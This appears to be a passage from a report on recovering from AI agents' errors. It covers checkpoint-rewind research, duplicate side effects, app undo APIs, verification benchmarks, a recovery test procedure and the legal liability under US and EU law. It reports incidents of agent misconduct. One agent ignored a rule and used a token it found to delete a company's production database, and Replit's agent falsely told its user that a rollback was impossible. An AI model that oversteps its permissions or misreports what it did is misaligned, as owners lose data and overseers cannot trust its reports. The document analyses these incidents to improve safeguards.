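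Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, took a lighter approach. An agent built on a language model keeps most of what it knows about a task in its context, which is text, so their system saves the text and the files together. Each time the model makes a decision, the system records a checkpoint

dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)

where cₜ is the agent's context and sₜ is the state of its working folder. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it goes through these steps:

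1. It reads a list of earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what it did after each one.
2. It chooses a checkpoint and writes a short note about the failed attempt, such as an assumption that turned out to be false.
3. The system restores the files and the context from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context, along with any notes from earlier attempts.
4. The agent continues from there.

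Zhuang and colleagues tested whether rewinding helps agents on 82 software engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. A program checked every submission and reported the first failed requirement to the agent. A run ended in failure when the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. GPT-5.4, a model several generations behind the newest, completed 62.2% of the assignments when it could only continue from where it was, and 87.8% when it could rewind. The gains were largest on the longer assignments.

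In one assignment, the agent had to repair a program that reads astronomical images and then list a set of test files, six of which were deliberately damaged. In each run the researchers describe, a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 mini, ran the listing tool with the wrong setting, and the tool overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that couldn't rewind made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Starting over restored the originals but also discarded the finished repairs, and none of 26 fresh attempts met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the tool, kept its repairs, chose the right setting and finished.

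The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version, with GPT-5.4 | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. If the system restores only the context, the agent has no record of changes that are still in the files, which is probably worse than knowing about them. Without the note, the agent can repeat its error. The difference between 62.2% and 65.9% means little because results varied between runs. In the main comparison, about a quarter of the combinations of task, method and model didn't get the same result in all three runs.

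In another test, Zhuang and colleagues had the agent resume 50 failed runs from the point of failure. It recovered 4 of them by continuing and 15 by rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing test set, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

These results make a good case for restoring an agent and its files together, at least for programming. Office work is harder in one respect, because no program detects that the agent has moved the wrong meeting. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on outside checks to detect when a run has stalled. Restoring also undoes later changes to the working folder and deletes new files. That is fine in a test where the agent works alone, but in a shared folder it could erase a colleague's work.

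### Emails and payments that happen twice

Restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email, and it can cause the agent to send a second one. Suppose the system saves a checkpoint at 10:00. At 10:05 the agent emails a venue to book March 19, and at 10:10 it ruins the budget spreadsheet. When the user restores the checkpoint, the spreadsheet is fine again, but the agent's context no longer contains the email, so the agent writes to the venue again. The second email may have different wording or ask for a different room. If the agent had paid a deposit, it might pay it twice.

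AgentRewind avoids part of this problem. It restores the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running them again, so an email sent at 9:55 goes out only once. The email sent at 10:05 could still go out twice because the agent redoes the steps after the checkpoint. The agent's note might mention that email, but the note is about why the attempt failed, and the email had nothing to do with the failure.

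The platform should therefore keep a *log of external effects* somewhere that a restore doesn't touch, and show it to the agent afterwards. The log needs an entry before and after each action. If it contains "about to email the venue" but no "sent", the computer may have crashed before or after the email left, so the agent should check the Sent folder on the mail server or ask the user. The log also needs the content of each message. If the restored agent now plans for March 12 and the earlier email gave a different date, the agent has to send the venue a correction rather than skip the email.

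Stripe and some other payment services accept an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the customer's software attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result and doesn't charge again. This protection fails if the agent generates a new random key after the restore. The software should build a key such as "launch-4821-venue-deposit" from the task and the step, or read the key from the log. Services don't keep keys forever, so after restoring an old checkpoint, the software should look for an earlier payment before making a new one.

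### Apple's UndoableIntent

A file snapshot can't reverse an action whose effects are on a server or spread across an app's database, but the app itself usually can. Apple lets developers supply the reverse operation through *UndoableIntent*, part of its App Intents framework. Apple's *App Intents updates* lists it among the June 2026 changes.

Suppose Siri archives a project in a task manager. The app's developer knows that this also hides the project's 40 tasks and turns off their reminders, and so can write an undo that restores the project, tasks and reminders. Neither Siri nor the operating system could infer those effects from the database file.

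Two other items on Apple's list help with recovery. CancellableIntent lets an app clean up when an action stops halfway, and indicates whether the user cancelled or the action timed out. SyncableEntity lets an app declare that an item has the same identifier on every device. The app needs this if the user asks on her laptop to undo a change Siri made on her phone.

Like Apple's confirmations, UndoableIntent works only in apps whose developers adopt it. It also covers only actions that go through App Intents, so an agent that clicks an app's Archive button gets whatever undo the app offers on screen. Undo in apps on Apple's systems is usually linear, so if Siri's actions join the same history as the user's, she may have to undo her own later edits before she can undo Siri's.

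AppFunctions on Android and WebMCP, a proposed standard for websites, similarly let developers declare actions that an agent can call by name. These declarations are a good place to name the action that reverses each one, because the agent already has to read them to find out what each action does.

### Combine platform and app recovery

The table compares undo in an app with the two kinds of restore that a platform can offer.

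| | Undo in the app | Restore the agent's working folder | Restore the whole PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes from the command line | Usually missed | Covered within the folder | Covered on the system drive |
| Other people's later work | Kept, if the undo is selective | At risk within the folder | Lost on the system drive |
| Effects beyond files, such as reminders | Covered, if the developer included them | Missed | Covered only if they are stored on the system drive |
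| Data on a server | Covered, if the app controls it | Missed | Missed |
| Emails already sent | Not recalled | Not recalled | Not recalled |
| Work for app developers | Separate work for each app | None | None |

Platform recovery covers old apps whose developers will never add an undo for agents. However, it operates on files and disks, not on items such as bookings or reminders. App recovery can be much more precise, but only in apps whose developers have built it.

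An operating system could combine them. Windows already has agent accounts and snapshots, and a feature that connected the two might work like this:

1. When an agent starts a task, the system takes a snapshot of the folders that the agent can write to.
2. It records every file the agent's account changes, with a label for the task and a fingerprint of the file after the agent's last change.
3. If the user undoes the task, the system compares each file with its fingerprint. If they match, nobody has changed the file since, and the system restores it from the snapshot. If they differ, it tries a merge or asks the user.
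4. For actions in apps that supply a reverse operation, it calls that operation and leaves the app's files alone.
5. It lists the emails, payments and other external effects that remain.

The third step is the main improvement over point-in-time restore, because the user's own files from the past day stay as they are. The fourth step handles the many apps that keep all their data in one database file, because restoring that file would also remove whatever the user had entered since.

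This design depends on the agent having its own account. A coding agent that runs in the developer's session would need reliable process tags instead, or the system couldn't tell whose changes to reverse. The snapshots would also need to last longer than 72 hours. Since they would cover only a few folders, many PCs might have room to keep them for a month, but an agent that edits video would soon use up the space.

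The YoloFS file system holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so rejected changes need no rollback. This works well for tasks the user plans to review anyway. Snapshots suit tasks whose results other programs need immediately, such as updating a calendar file that has to sync before the next meeting.

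## Test whether recovery works

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* until 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared from a server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. This may well not have been an agent error. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted everything. But TV4 found that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), and its own investigation blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

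Regardless of who deleted the edit, the backup failed, according to Mia Lindqvist, TV4's program director. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the whole season again.

A backup can fail long before anyone needs it, either because it stopped running or because it skips a folder that matters, and nobody finds out until they try to restore something. Backups can also look unavailable when they exist. Good Morning America reported that this happened with backups of the PocketOS database in the hosting company's interface.

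The presence of an undo command doesn't show that recovery works. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased later edits.

### What to measure

A recovery test needs at least six measures.

| Measure | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Wrong effects removed | How many of the agent's wrong changes are gone, counting anything the repair itself leaves behind |
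| Later work kept | How many legitimate edits from after the error survive |
| External effects disclosed | How many emails, payments and similar effects the system lists for the user |
| Time to notice | How long it takes until a person realizes that something is wrong |
| Time to restore | How long it takes from then until people can work normally |
| Ordinary users who succeed | How many typical users can do it without an administrator |

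The tester should keep these scores separate. If a restore removes all ten wrong changes but also erases all ten later edits, an average of 50% hides the loss of everyone's work since the error.

The tester should set rules for some cases in advance. For example, if a colleague changes a value after the agent has changed it, the tester should count her edit as later work and no longer expect the old value to return.

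Together, the time to notice and the time to restore have to fit within the grace period.

### TaskVM checks the result, not the agent's report

Many agents decide for themselves when a task is complete. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, describe a prototype called TaskVM that checks the applications instead. It represents a task as three sets of facts. Suppose a user wants to postpone a project briefing by a day:

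- The *desired state* is what the agent should bring about, here the new date in the calendar and in the team announcement.
- The *preserved state* is what must stay as it is, such as a flight that the user has already booked.
- The *observed state* is what the applications currently show on the screen.

The task is complete only if

(observed ⊨ desired) and (observed ⊨ preserved)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". An agent that moves the briefing and also changes the flight has therefore failed. The same condition works well for a repair. The desired state is then the set of old values that should return, and the preserved state is everything people have done since.

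A separate verifier uses new screenshots to check whether the condition holds, without access to the agent's reasoning. It also requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, so the agent is not credited for a date that was already right.

This independence is limited because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was both the agent and the verifier in the experiments, and two copies of one model may misread a screen in the same way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that a screenshot can't prove what happened in the underlying system. For example, a booking page may show a flight as cancelled even though the airline hasn't processed the refund.

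TaskVM labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. It undoes reversible actions with ordinary clicks, sends a correction or cancellation for compensatable ones, and locks irreversible ones. When the user asks for a rollback, a preview shows which steps TaskVM can restore and which effects will remain.

#### The benchmark

Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 tasks in simulated office, social and media apps. They compared it with an agent that acted directly on screenshots and one that wrote a plan first, both using the same model. Each task had up to ten checks. Some resemble the measures above, such as whether a requested rollback restored the earlier state and whether the agent overwrote something that belonged to somebody else. Another confirms that the test software didn't reset the data, which could make a failed recovery look successful.

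| | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed every check | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Average share of checks passed | 87.0% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| Earlier state restored, where this applied | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Total running time | 5.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.9 hours |

TaskVM's lead in the first row could easily be luck. It passed six tasks that the direct agent failed, but failed three that the direct agent passed. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long, which may not matter for a job that runs overnight but would for a user who is waiting.

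The restoration row is less decisive than it looks because the other two agents had no restore command and could hardly have scored anything. TaskVM's own score is more informative, but four successes in six trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. TaskVM passed every check on only one of the three tasks designed around a rollback, and on none of the three designed around an irreversible action. The other agents passed none of these six tasks.

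TaskVM passed 17 of 18 additional, harder tests from its development. The only failure was another rollback, which a timing conflict blocked. Yang and colleagues conclude that rollback is the hardest TaskVM feature to make reliable.

### People can feel in control without recovering more

Yang and colleagues then asked 37 people, mostly from universities, to supervise an agent using two interfaces. One was TaskVM, and the other combined a video of the agent's screen with a chat for typing instructions. Each person did three tasks with each interface. In one task, the agent sent a message saying the weekly meeting had moved to Thursday, and the experimenter then asked for an undo. The interface was supposed to tell the participant that sending the message was irreversible.

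The study used a recording of the agent's work, so participants saw the same steps and errors with both interfaces. Variation between agent runs therefore could not affect the comparison of how people experienced the interfaces.

Participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat. They also rated their trust higher with TaskVM, at 5.54 compared with 4.36. Eleven people used TaskVM's rollback a total of 17 times, while two people asked for a rollback in the chat four times between them. Most of the TaskVM rollbacks happened in tasks where nobody had asked for one.

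But the participants' interventions were no more successful. At the moment of intervention, 12 of 35 scored attempts were correct with each interface. By the end of the task, 18 of 35 were correct with each.

These equal scores are odd because nobody succeeded with both interfaces. If success with one had been independent of success with the other, we would expect about nine of the 37 people to have succeeded with both by the end. The assigned tasks or their order may have largely determined who succeeded, so the scores don't show whether TaskVM helps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't demonstrate real recovery.

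The study also asked some participants what the agent had changed and what its current goal was. People were about 70% confident in their answers with both interfaces, but they got every question right in 57% of cases with TaskVM and 45% with the chat. The difference in accuracy is weak evidence because there were only about 20 sets of answers per interface. People were overconfident with both interfaces, and a good rollback button could make this worse if they check less because they expect to be able to undo everything.

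Fourteen participants later returned to try TaskVM with a live agent and their own tasks. Two asked for automatic checkpoints. The researchers didn't score whether these tasks succeeded, and most of those who returned had found TaskVM much less work than the chat. A company therefore shouldn't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out whether its undo works.

### What people want from a repair

Restoring the exact earlier state is often impossible, for example after an agent has shared a confidential file. Someone then has to choose among imperfect repairs. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) studies what people want in this situation.

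The researchers first had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible plans for repairing it. Twenty people with programming skills compared some of the plans and explained their choices. From these explanations, the researchers derived eight qualities of a repair, including speed, focus, thoroughness, communication and respect for the user's choices. Another 230 people then rated plans on these qualities and picked the better plan of each pair, which produced 1,130 judgments.

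People preferred fast plans that concentrated on the main problem. A plan rated one point higher for speed, on a five-point scale, had about 29% higher odds of being chosen, other ratings being equal. An extra point for focus raised the odds by about 28%, while an extra point for thoroughness lowered them by about 27%. The other five qualities had no reliable effect overall, although some mattered more in particular settings. In mental health support scenarios, for instance, people gave more weight to communication and to the user's choices.

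These are averages over people who disagreed a lot. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people have different values, which is plausible, but some raters may also have found long technical scenarios hard to judge. The raters were also reading about somebody else's problem, and a person whose own files are missing might care more about getting all of them back.

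#### BackBench

Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a set of 50 repair tasks on a Linux desktop. Each starts after the harm has happened and gives the agent either 15 or 50 steps. In one task, an agent has posted a spreadsheet with sensitive employee data in a public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. In a good repair, the agent deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the right channel and tells the people affected.

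The researchers compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The basic version started the repair right away. The other two each wrote ten plans first and selected one. GPT-4.1 made the selection in one version, using the list of eight qualities, and a small model trained on the 1,130 judgments made it in the other. People then watched videos of two repairs at a time and chose the better one.

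| Version | Rating compared with the basic agent | How often people would prefer it to the basic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan selected by the trained model | +120 points | 67% |
| Plan selected by GPT-4.1 with the list | +75 points | 61% |

The points work like chess ratings, so they compare the agents with each other but don't measure how many of the 50 problems each agent fixed. An agent could win most of its comparisons and still leave half the damage in place if its rivals left more. The instructions also told viewers to prefer the faster agent when two repairs had the same result.

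The gain is still useful, especially because it was largest when the agent had only 15 steps. It seems sensible for an agent that has just caused damage to write several plans before acting. But a company also needs to count what each repair restored, because people prefer quick, narrow repairs and could favor one that misses a few files.

### When the agent that erred should make the repair

The agent that made the error can usually start repairing it first, because it has a record of its own steps and is already connected to the right applications. In the chat channel example, more people may open the spreadsheet if it stays there until an administrator removes it.

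Whatever misled the agent may still be in its context when it tries to recover. If it deleted a draft because it believed the draft was an old copy, it may see nothing to repair, or it may "restore" the wrong file. In the profile directory case, the agent made the damage worse by trying to undo it. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that a rollback wouldn't work.

BackBench doesn't settle the question. It created the damage with a program and described it to the agent, so the agent didn't have to discover the error and didn't hold a false belief that had caused it. In AgentRewind, agents repaired their own work with good results, but an outside program had told them that something was wrong.

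It seems reasonable to let the agent make the repair itself in two situations. In the first, the system saved a way to reverse the action exactly before the agent took it, and nobody has changed the object since, so the agent can call the undo command instead of inventing a repair. In the second, harm is still spreading and the agent can stop it with a step that is easy to reverse, such as withdrawing access to a shared file.

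In other cases, the agent should stop, report what it did and leave the logs alone. A person can then decide what to do, perhaps with help from a second agent that receives the logs and the user's original request but not the first agent's explanation. The second agent may misread an ambiguous request in the same way, since Jones and colleagues found that wording that misleads one agent often misleads others. In every case, a person or system other than the agent that made the repair should check the result.

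### A test procedure with a worked case

A hypothetical museum wants to test whether it can recover from its agent's errors. A lecture on May 4 has been cancelled, and the museum would normally ask the agent to remove it from the program. In the test, the agent removes the May 14 lecture instead.

1. *Prepare a copy.* The tester copies the museum's shared drive, calendar and mail accounts, and directs all outgoing messages to a test mailbox. She writes down the correct final state before anyone tries to restore it.
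2. *Seed the error.* A script deletes six files about the May 14 lecture, clears three cells in the shared schedule and deletes a calendar entry. That makes ten wrong changes. It also tells the speaker and the caterer that the lecture is off. The script uses the agent's account and the same mix of clicks and commands that the agent would use.
3. *Add later human work.* A colleague adds a new lecture to the schedule, corrects a text in the lecture folder and saves a photo there. She also notices that the room for May 14 is missing and enters a smaller one. These are four edits to keep. Because she has filled one of the cleared cells, nine wrong changes remain to be removed.
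4. *Wait for someone to notice.* Ten staff members each get their own copy and do some ordinary work in it every day for a week. They don't know what is wrong. After a week, the tester tells anyone who hasn't noticed.
5. *Restore.* Each person tries to repair the damage with the tools and instructions that the museum's staff normally have. The tester times them and doesn't help.
6. *Compare.* A program reads the files, the schedule and the calendar directly and compares them with the state the tester wrote down. It doesn't rely on a message that the recovery has succeeded.

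The museum tests two ways to recover. One restores the whole shared drive to its state on the night before the error. The other runs a command that undoes everything the agent did for this task. The museum sets its thresholds before the test.

| Measure | Threshold | Restore the shared drive | Undo the agent's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes removed | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Later edits kept | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
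| External messages disclosed | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Staff who notice within a week | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Median time to restore | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 5 minutes |
| Staff who succeed without help | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Restoring the drive fails because it misses the calendar entry, which is on a different service, and erases all four later edits. Only an administrator can start the restore, which also explains the three hours.

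The undo command is much better, but it fails too. The agent told the speaker by email and the caterer through a form on the caterer's website, and the log doesn't include web forms. The command would therefore restore the lecture but not the catering. The museum can add web forms to the log or stop the agent from submitting them, and then run the test again.

A museum might accept a lower threshold for some measures. For example, if the undo command missed one calendar entry but told the user, she could fix it by hand. The museum shouldn't lower the threshold for preserving later edits, because a colleague who loses her work may not know that anyone restored anything.

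#### How many runs are enough

One successful run proves little. If a recovery method fails with probability q each time, the chance that it gets through n independent runs without a failure is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A method that fails one time in ten would pass a single run 90% of the time, but 30 runs in a row only about 4% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in twenty with similar confidence takes 59 clean runs. The museum can't ask ten employees to do this every month, but a script can seed the error, add the edits, start the recovery and compare the results overnight. The museum then needs people only to test whether they notice the error and can find the undo command. Ten people give a rough answer, since 9 out of 10 could easily succeed even if a quarter of all staff would fail.

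The runs should differ, because 59 copies of one easy case test only that case. Some should have no edits after the error, and others should have a later edit to the same cell the agent changed. The error should sometimes come from a click and sometimes from a command. A few runs should use the live agent with no seeded error, since it may do damage that nobody thought to script.

The museum should also disable the main backup in some runs to find out whether anyone gets a warning and whether a second copy exists. When a restore succeeds, somebody should open the files, because a video project, for example, can come back complete and still be useless if its links to the footage are broken. The test should be repeated after each change to the agent, the apps or the storage, since any of these changes could break a backup that used to work.

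## Assign responsibility to platforms, app developers and agent builders

Organizations that find a gap by testing often need another company to close it. The museum that tested its recovery can stop its agent from submitting web forms, but only the agent's builder can add form submissions to the log, and only the caterer can change its own website.

Assigning responsibility to a company is easier if three questions are kept separate: who can prevent or reverse the error at the lowest cost, who is legally required to do so, and who pays for the damage if nobody does. The answers can differ. For example, a cloud provider may be able to add a grace period before deletion within days, but have no legal duty to do so and leave its customer to pay for the lost data.

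### Compare what safeguards cost and prevent

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can avoid a loss at the lowest cost the *cheapest cost avoider*. A precaution is worth taking if

B < ΔP × L

where B is its cost, ΔP is the amount by which it lowers the probability of a loss, and L is the size of the loss.

In this invented example, agents on one operating system use 2,000 apps and cause $20 million of damage a year. Adding undo for agents would cost each app developer $5,000 a year and prevent 80% of the damage if every app had it. Snapshots would cost the platform $3 million a year and prevent 50%. Together, they would prevent 90%. The last row assumes that the 100 most used apps account for 70% of the additional damage prevented by adding undo to snapshots.

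| Policy | Yearly cost | Damage prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo in every app | $10 million | $16 million | $6 million |
| Platform snapshots | $3 million | $10 million | $7 million |
| Both | $13 million | $18 million | $5 million |
| Snapshots, and undo in the 100 most used apps | $3.5 million | $15.6 million | $12.1 million |

Requiring undo from every developer is the worst use of money once the platform has snapshots, because most of the 2,000 apps have few agent users. Real costs may be quite different, but the pattern seems likely wherever a few apps get most of the use.

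The platform in this example spends $3 million, but its users get the $10 million in savings. The cheapest cost avoider may therefore do nothing unless customers, competitors or the law give it a reason to act.

### The case for each party, and its weakness

App developers know best what their apps' actions do and how to reverse them. But some apps are built by one person in their spare time, and others have no active developer. Developers may also object that they never asked for agents to use their apps, and that someone else earns the subscription fees for those agents.

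App developers also depend on the platforms for information. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked how to mark risky actions, whether Siri keeps an audit trail that apps can show their users, and what happens when a task fails halfway. An Apple engineer replied that the session was about a different framework and suggested asking in the main forums. Apple documents some of the answers elsewhere, but small developers have to find them.

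Platforms can protect users of every app at once, but they seldom have information about how important a file is to its user. Many platform companies also sell their own agents, so they have a commercial interest in the safety rules that rival agents must follow.

Agent builders choose when an agent acts without asking, and they can charge more for an agent that needs less supervision. They see errors from many customers and can fix common ones in the next release. This makes a strong moral case for giving them most of the responsibility. However, an agent builder can't restore a file that another company's server has erased, and it may not know whether a backup exists.

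Users and the firms that deploy agents choose the permissions and backups, and they know which data they most need to keep. They often choose badly because the options are confusing, as with the folder permissions on Windows. Some victims made no choice, like the colleague whose draft disappeared from the shared folder.

### The dispute over PocketOS

People drew very different lessons from the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying, "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API." He blamed the whole industry, which he thought was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards. Crane also said the agent had ignored a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission.

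Railway, the cloud provider, stressed that its API had treated the agent's request like one from any customer's script. Abdelwahab wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. But he conceded that Railway's token page didn't make it obvious which level of access to choose, so the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Tom's Hardware read this as an apparent admission of some fault. It had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

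Several of the site's readers blamed the user. One asked why anybody would give an agent permission to run the delete command. Another thought Crane should have kept the agent away from the live system. Both readers assumed Crane knew what he was allowing, but the agent had found the token by itself.

Railway could probably have prevented this loss at the lowest cost, since it had already built a delay for its dashboard. Extending the delay to the API took only days, and it protects every customer from both agents and careless scripts. Crane could have kept a copy with another company, but relying on that precaution would require every Railway customer to do the same.

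Cursor was responsible for preventing the agent from using a token it had no reason to use. An instruction in the agent's context evidently wasn't enough, so Cursor should have enforced the restriction in code. This was harder than Railway's task, because Cursor would have to recognize destructive commands for thousands of services, while Railway only had to delay its own.

Railway did the recovery work, and PocketOS and its customers bore the disruption. Crane's explanation fairly describes the industry, but it doesn't identify what any one company should change. The companies are also easy to confuse. Mallett's article wrongly describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, which only supplied the model. A customer who wants compensation from "the agent builder" may have to choose between Cursor and Anthropic.

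### US law on mistaken orders

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA uses the term *electronic agent* for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. A web store's ordering system qualifies, and a modern AI agent arguably does too.

Section 10 of UETA gives individuals a right to cancel some mistaken orders. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100, and the store's system accepts the order without giving her a chance to catch or correct the error. She can cancel if she promptly reports the error, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and hasn't benefited from them. The store can't take this right away by contract, but it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen.

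The rule in section 10 of UETA therefore binds sellers and others who deal with individuals through automated systems. It doesn't fit an error by the shopper's own agent, because it covers an individual's error in dealing with *another* party's electronic agent, and the official comment limits it to human error. The agent's error could be treated as the shopper's because UETA attributes a tool's actions to the person using it, but the comment makes that argument difficult. The comment still allows a court to apply the ordinary law of mistake.

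Another part of section 10 may be more useful, and it covers machine errors as well as human ones. If a buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can cancel an order containing an error the procedure would have caught. For example, a store and a shopper could agree that the store will check each order against the shopper's spending limit. If the agent sends the limit and the store skips the check, the shopper would have a good argument for canceling an order over the limit.

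Without such an agreement, the law firm Proskauer expects the user to be bound in most cases. In one of its examples, a person asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and receives 101 two-packs. In another, an agent with a $100 limit for running shoes spends £250. The store has done nothing wrong in either case. Proskauer sees more room for dispute if the developer has programmed the agent to favor a partner's products, because UETA assumes that a tool's programmers and users want roughly the same thing.

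### EU law on orders and withdrawals

Article 11 of the European Union's 2000 E-Commerce Directive requires online sellers to let customers find and correct input errors before they place an order. Businesses can agree among themselves to waive this requirement, and it doesn't apply to contracts made entirely by email.

A seller with an ordinary review page has probably complied with Article 11, even if an agent clicks through the page without the customer seeing it. The requirement is less clear when an agent orders through an API that has no review page. The seller must give the customer a way to correct the order, and the text doesn't settle whether letting the customer's agent correct it is enough.

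The newer *withdrawal function* helps more because it comes after the purchase. Directive 2023/2673 added the rule to EU consumer law, and Better Regulation's *Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023) reproduces it. A trader that sells to consumers through a website or app must display a button labeled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer gives her name, identifies the contract, and confirms the withdrawal with a second button. The requirement began on June 19, 2026, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*.

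EU consumers can normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. This applies whether or not they or their agent made a mistake. A shopper with 101 unwanted two-packs of dog food can send them back, though she may have to pay the postage.

The right of withdrawal has large gaps. It excludes personalized goods and goods that spoil quickly, according to Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops*. It also excludes hotel rooms and car rentals for fixed dates, the sort of bookings people ask agents to make. The right depends on national law, and Belgium had not yet adopted the rules around the June deadline. An agent can also press both buttons by mistake, and the text provides no button for reversing a withdrawal.

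### An accessibility rule for risky web pages

Web developers may already know a similar rule from the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Criterion 3.3.4 of WCAG 2.2 applies to pages where users make legal commitments or payments, change or delete their stored data, or submit test answers. Such a page must do at least one of three things: check users' input for errors and let them correct it, let them reverse the submission, or let them review and confirm everything before it becomes final.

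The guidelines bind a website's owner only when a law or contract adopts them. For example, a US federal rule for state and local governments adopts version 2.1, which contains the same criterion.

The criterion applies to a page regardless of who operates it. A page where submissions are reversible protects a user from her agent's errors as well as her own. But a developer can also comply by adding only a confirmation page, which an agent can click through in a second. Developers who expect agents should therefore make submissions reversible where possible. The criterion covers only web pages, so it doesn't protect a user whose agent deletes data through an API instead.

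### Compensation for deleted data in the EU

Of the rules discussed here, only the EU's new product liability law, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), specifically provides compensation for deleted data. It requires manufacturers to pay for damage that a defective product causes, even if they were not negligent. The directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product, and it counts companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers.

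However, the directive protects only people, not companies, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, even if it is also used privately. The table applies the directive to some errors an agent might make.

| Loss | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Family photos with no copy | Yes, if a defect caused the loss |
| Family photos that the user can restore at no cost | Probably none, because she has lost nothing of value |
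| Draft in a shared office folder | No, because it is work data |
| Family photos that also appear on a business's website | No, because someone also uses them for work |
| Hotel booking in the wrong part of town | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Private letter sent to the wrong person | Not for the leak itself, though privacy law may apply |

Neither PocketOS nor the colleague with the draft would have received compensation under the directive. For private data, though, it gives manufacturers a good reason to provide undo. A user who can recover her photos for free usually has no loss to claim. If she has to pay a recovery service and the product was defective, the manufacturer owes her that cost.

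The main uncertainty is whether an agent that makes an error is *defective*, meaning that it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Nobody can reasonably expect an agent never to make an error, and the directive adds that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. A court might still expect an agent to move photos to the trash if that was as easy as deleting them permanently.

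The explanatory part of the directive favors the injured person in several ways (European Union, 2024). Warnings can't make a defective product safe, so a line such as "agents can make mistakes" won't protect the manufacturer. Foreseeable use includes a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and a court could reason the same way about a user who approves her fiftieth prompt without reading it. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior also remains liable for the harm this behavior causes.

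A court must also consider the other products that people can be expected to use with the product in question. An agent builder should know that many delete commands bypass the trash. The same argument may eventually apply to app developers, as it gets harder for them to claim they didn't expect agents to use their apps.

The injured person doesn't have to be the agent's user. Suppose a man approves a deletion without reading the prompt, and the agent erases his roommate's photos. The manufacturer's liability may be reduced if the injured person was at fault, but not because of something a third party did. If the agent was defective, the roommate could claim the full amount despite the man's carelessness, whereas the man might get less if the photos were his own.

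Defects in AI systems are hard to prove, so the directive allows a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible. This evidence could include the agent's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the directive's start a day earlier, so it covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law. Agents get new models every few months, but an update counts as a new product only if it is a *substantial modification*, roughly an unforeseen change in what the product does that also adds risk. Whether a new model qualifies may depend on what the company wrote in its first risk assessment.

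### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. It has no separate category for agents, but its general definitions cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

The duty of human oversight, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to monitor a system, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The provider, which develops the system, must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the deployer (the organization that uses the system) to take, or do both.

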